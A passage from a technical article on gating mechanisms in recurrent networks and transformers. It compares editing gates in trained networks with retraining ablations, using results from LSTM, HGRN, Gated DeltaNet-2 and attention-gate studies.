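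There are also theoretical reasons to expect gates to work collectively. Can and colleagues studied how small disturbances fade in GRUs and LSTMs with random weights. Any disturbance is a combination of patterns, called modes, and the network multiplies each mode by its own factor at every step. A factor of 0.5 nearly erases a mode within ten steps, while a mode with a factor close to 1 lasts much longer. In a GRU whose update gates are each either 0 or 1, the share of modes with a factor of exactly 1 equals the share of gates at 1. An LSTM's forget gates produce long-lasting modes in a similar way.

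*Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab, 2021) studies a related continuous-time network in which a gate at 0 freezes its unit. When the gates behave like switches, the network can reach a state in which some disturbances neither grow nor fade, so it can add up its inputs and hold the total. Earlier models needed finely tuned weights or special symmetries to do this. Whether the network reaches this state depends on averages across the network, including the average gate value, so no single gate determines it.

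On this account, one forget gate among 650 contributes very little to the layer's total capacity for slow memory, so clamping it should barely reduce that capacity. But the theory describes random networks before training and doesn't predict what a trained network will store in its slow modes. Training could still put a particular memory, such as a subject's grammatical number, in just one or two cells.

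An experimenter could distinguish these cases by clamping progressively larger random groups of forget gates. If a behaviour depends on many gates, performance should decline steadily as the groups grow, and groups of the same size should do similar damage. If it depends on only two gates in a layer of 650, a random group of 65 would miss both about 81% of the time, so clamping most groups would do little harm and clamping a few would do a lot.

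## Removing a gate and retraining the network

An edit changes a gate in a trained network without changing the weights, to test whether that network uses the gate. A retraining ablation removes the gate from the design and trains a new network without it, to test whether a network of this design needs such a gate. During training, the remaining parts can learn to compensate for the gate's absence. This compensation goes much further than self-repair, which happens within one forward pass.

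Retraining ablations usually remove every gate of one kind, such as all the forget gates, so the fair comparison is with an edit to all of those gates at once. The two experiments can give four combinations of results:

| | Retrained network does as well | Retrained network does worse |
|---|---|---|
| Edit does damage | This network relies on the gate, but another can learn to manage without it | This network relies on the gate, and training found no good substitute |
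| Edit does no damage | This network doesn't use the gate, and the task probably doesn't require it | The gate may have helped mainly during training, or the edit was too mild |

Networks can learn to rely on SwiGLU gates without needing them to perform well. Setting the gates' large values to zero badly damaged small trained models, yet models trained from the start without such large values did about as well as ordinary ones. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model with ungated feed-forward neurons. It reached a perplexity of 10.1, the same as the SwiGLU version, even though closing all the gates in the trained SwiGLU model would silence every feed-forward neuron.

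The opposite case, a gate that matters more for training than for the finished network, is harder to demonstrate, but Qiu and colleagues provide part of the evidence. They trained 48-layer transformers with and without gates on the attention output, at two learning rates (the size of each training step). At the lower rate, perplexity was 7.42 without gates and 7.29 with them. Doubling the rate raised the ungated model's perplexity to 9.20, but the gated model's only to 7.33. Adding a normalisation step lowered the ungated model's perplexity at the higher rate to 7.41. Much of the gates' benefit at that rate therefore came from stabilising training, which other components can also do. Editing the gates after training can't measure that benefit.

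A poor result after retraining can also mean that a substitute exists but training failed to find it. Sigmoid gates learn slowly near 0 and 1, where their gradients are tiny. Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks*, addressed this by adjusting the forget gate f with a second gate r:

g = r · (1 − (1 − f)²) + (1 − r) · f²

When f is 0.9 and r is 1, the effective gate g is 0.99. An ordinary forget gate can also reach 0.99, so the main benefit is that such values become easier to learn. The change, combined with a wider spread of starting values, let LSTMs solve synthetic memory tasks that standard LSTMs cannot.

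### LSTMs with fewer gates

The original 1997 LSTM had only input and output gates. Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000, because the state of a cell that can't discard anything may grow without limit. In 2015, Greff and colleagues compared eight variants of the LSTM in 5,400 experiments, including versions without an input gate, a forget gate or an output gate. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate* (van der Westhuizen and Lasenby, 2018) reports that none of the variants significantly improved on the standard design and that the forget gate proved essential.

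Greff and colleagues hadn't tried a forget gate alone. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby did, with this network:

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + (1 − f_t) · c̃_t

h_t = c_t

It beat the standard LSTM at recognising handwritten digits read one pixel at a time (99.0% against 98.5%), the same digits with their pixels shuffled (92.5% against 91.0%) and types of heartbeat (89.4% against 87.4%). It was also better at reproducing a short sequence after a delay of 500 steps. The two networks performed nearly equally well at adding two marked numbers from a long list.

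"Forget gate alone" is slightly misleading, because the factor 1 − f_t still controls what enters the cell, so one gate handles both forgetting and input, as in a GRU. Gu and colleagues likewise found that tying the input gate to the forget gate made a negligible difference to performance. The 2018 network also dropped the tanh on the cell's output and depended on special starting values for its forget gates. With the usual values, the gates would start at about 0.73 and keep 4% of a memory after ten steps. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby started the forget gates of the slowest cells at 0.9987, which keeps 97% after twenty steps.

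The standard LSTM got the same kind of starting values, so those values alone don't explain the gap. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby think the simpler network won because it was easier to train, and they expected the standard LSTM to do better at predicting the next word. None of the five tasks involved language, so the result is weak evidence about whether a language model needs its input and output gates.

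### Forgetting at a fixed rate

Evidence from language came with HGRN, a recurrent network whose forget gates depend only on the current input. Qin, Yang and Zhong (2023), in *Hierarchically Gated Recurrent Neural Network for Sequence Modeling*, gave each forget gate λ a learned minimum, γ:

λ_t = γ + (1 − γ) · μ_t

Here μ_t is an ordinary sigmoid gate. The minimum rises from layer to layer, so the upper layers tend to retain information for longer. The table shows three versions with one billion parameters, each trained on 10 billion tokens.

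| Version | Perplexity | Extra loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 4.14 | – |
| Forget gate fixed at its learned minimum | 4.84 | 0.16 |
| No forget gate | 57.42 | 2.63 |

Removing the gate and retraining raises perplexity from 4.14 to 57.42, but a fixed rate of forgetting, which doesn't respond to the input, avoids about 94% of the extra loss. The network mostly needs some way to forget, and choosing when to forget accounts for the remaining 0.16 nats. That difference is still meaningful, since a transformer of the same size scored 4.56, better than the fixed-rate version and worse than the full one.

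The other gates mattered less. In a model with about 46 million parameters, removing the input gate raised perplexity from 24.14 to 25.03, and removing the output gate raised it to 25.50. Fixing the forget gate at its minimum raised it to 27.70. In this model the input gate is 1 − λ_t, so removing it lets new content in at full strength.

These networks provide another reason to distrust average gate values. Without the learned minimums, HGRN's forget gates averaged between 0.52 and 0.63 in each layer, while those of LRU, an earlier network with fixed rates, averaged 0.75 to 0.79. LRU kept more of its state at each step but predicted text considerably worse.

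### Separate gates for erasing and writing

In an LSTM, tying the input gate to the forget gate costs little. *Gated DeltaNet-2* tests a similar tie in a more elaborate memory, a matrix that stores many pairs of keys and values. At each token, the network does the following:

1. It lets the whole memory decay, at a separate rate for each channel of the key.
2. It reads what the memory holds under the current key and subtracts it. An erase gate sets how much each channel of the key contributes to this reading.
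3. It writes the new value under the same key. A write gate sets how much of each channel of the value goes in.

An earlier design, KDA, used a single number for both erasing and writing. The table compares KDA with versions that have finer or more independent gates. All models have 1.3 billion parameters. The retrieval columns give the percentage of hidden items that each model retrieved, first with one item in a text of about 2,000 tokens and then with several competing items in a text of about 4,000 tokens.

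| Erase and write gates | Perplexity | One item | Competing items |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number for both (KDA) | 16.81 | 63.2 | 28.0 |
| Erase gate averaged over channels | 16.55 | 71.4 | 30.6 |
| Write gate averaged over channels | 16.12 | 84.6 | 35.2 |
| Both per channel, but tied together | 16.07 | 85.2 | 35.1 |
| Both per channel and separate | 15.90 | 89.8 | 37.8 |

The comparison of tied and separate gates is the best controlled. Both versions had the same number of parameters, random seed and order of training data, and the tied version used the average of the two gates for both jobs. Separating the gates lowered the loss on ordinary text by only 0.01 nats but improved retrieval by 4.6 and 2.7 points. Each figure comes from one run. Averaged over a broader set of retrieval tasks, the gain was 0.36 points. The benefit is probably real but small, since this gain is about three times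 the standard deviation between runs of the full model with different seeds.

The two rows with averaged gates are harder to interpret. The paper describes averaging a gate over its channels and then using the average to "broadcast the scalar back at runtime", which could mean either training a model that way or editing a finished one. If the models were trained that way, the 18-point fall in retrieval with an averaged erase gate means that training couldn't make up for the coarser gate. If the gate was averaged after training, the fall shows only that the finished model depended on differences between channels.

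Whether a network needs a particular property of a gate also depends on the task. Doubling the erase gate's range, from 0–1 to 0–2, made no consistent difference to language modelling or retrieval, but it helped small models trained to track repeated rearrangements of three objects. Their accuracy on long sequences was 74.2% with the doubled range and 18.3% with the normal one, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing. If the erase gate has the same value b in every channel, the update multiplies the old content under the current key by 1 − b. Values of b between 0 and 1 can only shrink that content, but b = 2 reverses its sign, which gives the network a way to represent a swap.

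### One gate per channel, head or token

Attention gates allow a direct test of how fine-grained a gate must be. Sun and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model with several kinds of gate and measured how often attention heads put much of their weight on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink.

| Gate on the attention output | Perplexity | Sink ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% |
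| One per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% |
| One per head | 10.1 | 6.4% |
| One per token, shared by all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% |

Gates for each channel or each head nearly eliminated sinks, but a single gate per token didn't, presumably because it can't suppress one head without suppressing the others. The gates also had to depend on the model's current state. When Sun and colleagues trained gates with fixed values, the sink ratio stayed between 41% and 44%, regardless of the gates' granularity.

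Qiu and colleagues found the same effect with gates specific to each head. The share of attention going to the first token, averaged over layers, fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In their 15-billion-parameter model, a gate for every channel of every head also lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761. One gate per head lowered it to 5.792, 88% of that improvement, while adding 1.6 million parameters instead of 201 million. The gates' position mattered more than their granularity, since channel-by-channel gates on the keys gave 6.016, hardly better than no gates.

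Finer gates don't guarantee a better network. In *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models*, Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues (2026) trained several recurrent designs to infer from context which of many hidden states each symbol in a sequence represented. Mamba-2, with one timestep gate (Δ) per head, reached 92% accuracy, while GLA, which gates each channel separately, reached 75%. The researchers attribute the gap to GLA not coordinating forgetting and writing, which Mamba-2 does by using Δ for both. That explanation seems to conflict with the advantage of separate gates in Gated DeltaNet-2. But Mamba-2's state was also about six times as large as GLA's, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the gates.

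Another comparison in the same study comes closer to removing one kind of gate. DeltaNet, which can replace individual associations but has no gate for clearing its memory quickly, scored 50%. Gated DeltaNet adds such a gate and scored 87%, but its state was also twice as large, which may account for some of the gain.

### Why retraining can't identify one unit's role

These experiments show that other mechanisms, as well as other gates, can substitute for a gate. Transformers learn attention sinks when they have no attention gates, but largely stop using them when trained with suitable gates. An LSTM can combine its input and forget gates with little loss in performance, and an attention head can share one gate among its 128 channels and keep most of the benefit of gating.

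This kind of redundancy is a property of the architecture and doesn't imply that the gates are interchangeable in a network already trained with all of them. Suppose an LSTM cell has learned to count by keeping both its forget gate f and its input gate near 1. Tying the input gate to 1 − f would stop the count, even if a network trained with tied gates could learn to count in another way. Similarly, a transformer trained with attention gates may have no attention sinks to compensate if an experimenter clamps those gates open.

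Retraining is even less informative when only a single gating unit is removed. If an experimenter removed the forget gate of unit 776 from the English LSTM and retrained the network from scratch, the new network could store plural subjects in any of its other cells and would probably perform as well as the old one. That would show that handling plurals doesn't require that particular cell, but not whether the original network used the gate.

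The effect would also be too small to measure. Three training runs of the full Gated DeltaNet-2 model, identical except for the random seed, had average perplexities with a standard deviation of 0.03, or about 0.002 nats. In the reasoning model that Mishra studied, the median effect of ablating one neuron was roughly one-ninetieth of that.

A compromise is to clamp the gate in the trained network, measure the drop in performance, and then continue training with the clamp in place. The initial drop shows how much the network relied on the gate, and the speed of recovery shows how easily the other units can learn to replace it.
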